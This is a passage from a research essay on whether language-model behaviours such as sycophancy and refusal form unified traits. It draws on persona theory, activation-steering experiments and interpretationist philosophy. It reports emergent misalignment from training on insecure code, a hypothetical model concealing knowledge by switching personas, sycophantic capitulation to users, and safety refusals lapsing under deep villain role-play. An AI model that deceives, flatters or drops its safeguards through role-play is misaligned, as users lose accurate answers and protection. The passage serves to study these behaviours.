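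Emergent misalignment is the best case for this account. A person who secretly puts security flaws in code is more likely than most people to be malicious. Training a model to write such code might therefore change which character it represents, and so change its replies on many unrelated subjects. The account also explains why the effect largely disappears when the user asks for insecure code, because a helpful character might write it on request. The essay compares this to a child who is praised for playing a bully in a school play and learns to act, not to bully.

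In a similar but more mechanical account, Beckmann and Butlin propose that some directions act as gateways, each giving access to many paths of computation that already exist in the weights. In support, they point out that steering along these directions works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in the last ones. We would expect this if the direction influenced which path the model took.

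They also describe work by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three models answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. The average activations for each role varied mostly along a few dimensions. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in one model, eight in another and nineteen in the third. The most important dimension measured how close a role was to the model's usual assistant role. Versions of the models that had not been trained as assistants also had this dimension.

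Beckmann and Butlin ran an experiment on a conversation in which a model had come to claim that it was conscious. They edited the activations stored from the model's earlier replies, moving them towards the usual assistant character, but left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a language model all ten times with the edited activations, and a ghost in the machine all ten times without the edit. This is good evidence that a stored representation helps to maintain a character. However, the experiment was small, used only one model, and did not test sycophancy or refusal.

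Some evidence also counts against a simple version of the persona account. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was true, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed its answer. Few human characters would behave like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant but did it badly, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. This may be right, but such explanations make the account hard to refute unless we can say in advance which mistakes would count against it.

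Some internal features appear only after a model has been trained as an assistant, and these often concern refusal or responses to false information. They made up under 1% of the features in one study but could still be important for those behaviours. The Assistant's preferences can also appear outside its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's unfinished message to continue, in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a water supply. It gave an 88% chance to the result that led to the puzzle and 1% to the other. The version without assistant training showed no such preference on average. A trait may therefore belong to the network more generally, and not just to the character it portrays.

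A more serious possibility is that no character has the trait. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it could switch to simulating Bob when asked about them. In the second case, the model's answers regularly conceal information it could give, but neither character is dishonest.

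It is also unclear how coherent the Assistant is. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post, argues that most major developers make almost no effort to give it a consistent character. If that is true, its traits may be a collection of separately trained habits. Li and colleagues' doubts about a general evil persona are another reason for caution, even in the case that seems to fit the account best.

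Even if the account is broadly correct, two mechanisms can belong to the same character without being bases of one trait. The same Assistant may be patient and curious, for example, but patience and curiosity are different traits. For two mechanisms to be bases of one trait, the model would need a more specific representation that influences both, such as a representation of the Assistant as eager to please.

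Researchers could look for a representation of eagerness to please by adapting Beckmann and Butlin's experiment. They would edit a conversation's stored activations along a candidate direction, then have the user either state a wrong opinion or express doubt. If the direction represents eagerness to please, the edit should change how often the model gives in to each, but not its accuracy without pressure or unrelated traits such as humour. Edits of the same size in random directions should do much less. The researchers could also restore the original outputs of the opinion heads. If this undid the edit's effect on how often the model gives in to stated opinions, the representation would have been working through those heads.

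A less demanding test could use probes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) hypothesises that behaviour carries over between situations through representations of personas, so probes that read these representations may generalise better than ordinary ones. If so, a persona probe trained on replies to stated opinions should also predict when a model will give in to doubt. Success would be weaker evidence than a successful edit, because a probe can detect something that has no effect on the reply.

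### Is fit with behaviour enough?

Some philosophers would say that we don't need to find any such representation. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense in light of them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that this view largely agrees with a dispositional account of the mind, since both attribute beliefs and desires based on how an agent is disposed to act. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that an interpretationist can therefore attribute beliefs and desires to a language model because of its overall behaviour, without requiring any particular internal structure.

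Interpretationism lets us count traits without examining the network's internals. We attribute one trait if it predicts a model's behaviour about as well as two would, because one is simpler. "It wants to please the user" would be a useful attribution if models that adopted users' opinions also gave in to their doubts. But for a model like Gemma, which adopted users' wrong opinions but hardly ever gave in to doubt alone, two attributions would predict behaviour much better than one. If two mechanisms produced the same replies to every prompt, an interpretationist would have no reason to count two traits.

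The best attribution may also depend on the conversation. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman propose that chatbots generally want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursue goals that the prompt gives them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this would not predict the character who claims to be conscious, because users can bring it out without explicit instructions. They think we could predict more by first working out which persona is active. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to a virtual agent tied to one conversation, not to the model as a whole. If he is right, a trait of the weights is a tendency to produce agents of a certain character.

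The usual worry is that fit with behaviour is too easy to achieve. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA could be said to have had a quasi-desire to know more about the people it talked to. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. This objection has more force against desires than against traits, because ELIZA did have a disposition to ask questions, whether or not it wanted to know the answers.

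In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Someone who takes this approach to traits would ask whether a model represents pleasing the user as a goal, and whether that representation affects its replies both when users state opinions and when they express doubt. An interpretationist could accept the same experimental results but would not make the trait's unity depend on them.

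### The criteria compared

The table applies the five criteria to four cases. "No evidence" means that no experiment described so far tests the connection between the mechanisms.

| Criterion | Two poisons in a vial | Stated opinion and bare doubt | Agreement and praise | Kinds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same role | Yes | Yes, if the role is giving up a correct answer under pressure | Only if the role is telling users what they want to hear | Only if the role is declining for any reason |
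| Shared component | No | Probably, but it also produces correct answers | Some evidence against | Some evidence for |
| Shared origin | Not specified | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Mutual support | No | Some evidence against | No evidence | No evidence |
| Shared character | Does not apply | No evidence | No evidence | Some evidence for harmful requests, none for the other kinds |

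The evidence in the last cell comes from role-play. Beckmann and Butlin report that a model still refuses harmful requests when it plays the villain Voldemort while keeping its usual assistant persona, but stops refusing them when the character is induced more deeply. This suggests that the persona affects safety refusals, but it doesn't show whether the persona also affects how the model responds when it can't hear a recording.

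The criteria conflict most clearly in the case of the vial. The poisons have the same role, but they share no component and don't sustain each other, since a chemist could filter out one and leave the other unchanged. Everyone can agree on these facts and on who would die from drinking the mixture. Chalmers has proposed testing such disagreements by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the phrase "one disposition", little is left to dispute except whether deadliness is a further property in addition to the two chemicals. Heil and a defender of the second-order view may think this is a real question, but no experiment on the vial would answer it.

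The disagreement about stated opinions and bare doubt is partly factual. Researchers don't yet know whether the two routes share a specific component, or whether one representation of the Assistant influences both. They could also test whether training a model to resist opinions makes it resist doubt. A developer who calls sycophancy one trait may be assuming that this training will carry over. That assumption could be false even though both routes have the same role, and the developer would then be wrong about the effect of the training, not just about what to call a trait.

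The steering experiments are evidence against agreement and praise sharing a component. They can't show whether the two mechanisms sustain each other through training, because they steer the model only during a single reply. But until somebody finds such a connection, reporting agreement and praise as two traits is more informative. Calling both "sycophancy" would still be consistent with the results.

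Refusal may count as one trait if we go by shared components, but as several if we go by roles. Joad and colleagues found the same latents in many kinds of refusal, which suggests a common final stage, but declining a request because it is harmful and declining one because it is impossible are easily described as different roles. Whether that stage is specific to refusal is a factual question. Even if it is, we could say either that one trait has several triggers or that several traits share a final stage. On either description, a developer who disabled that stage to stop needless safety refusals would risk also removing replies such as "I can't hear this recording."
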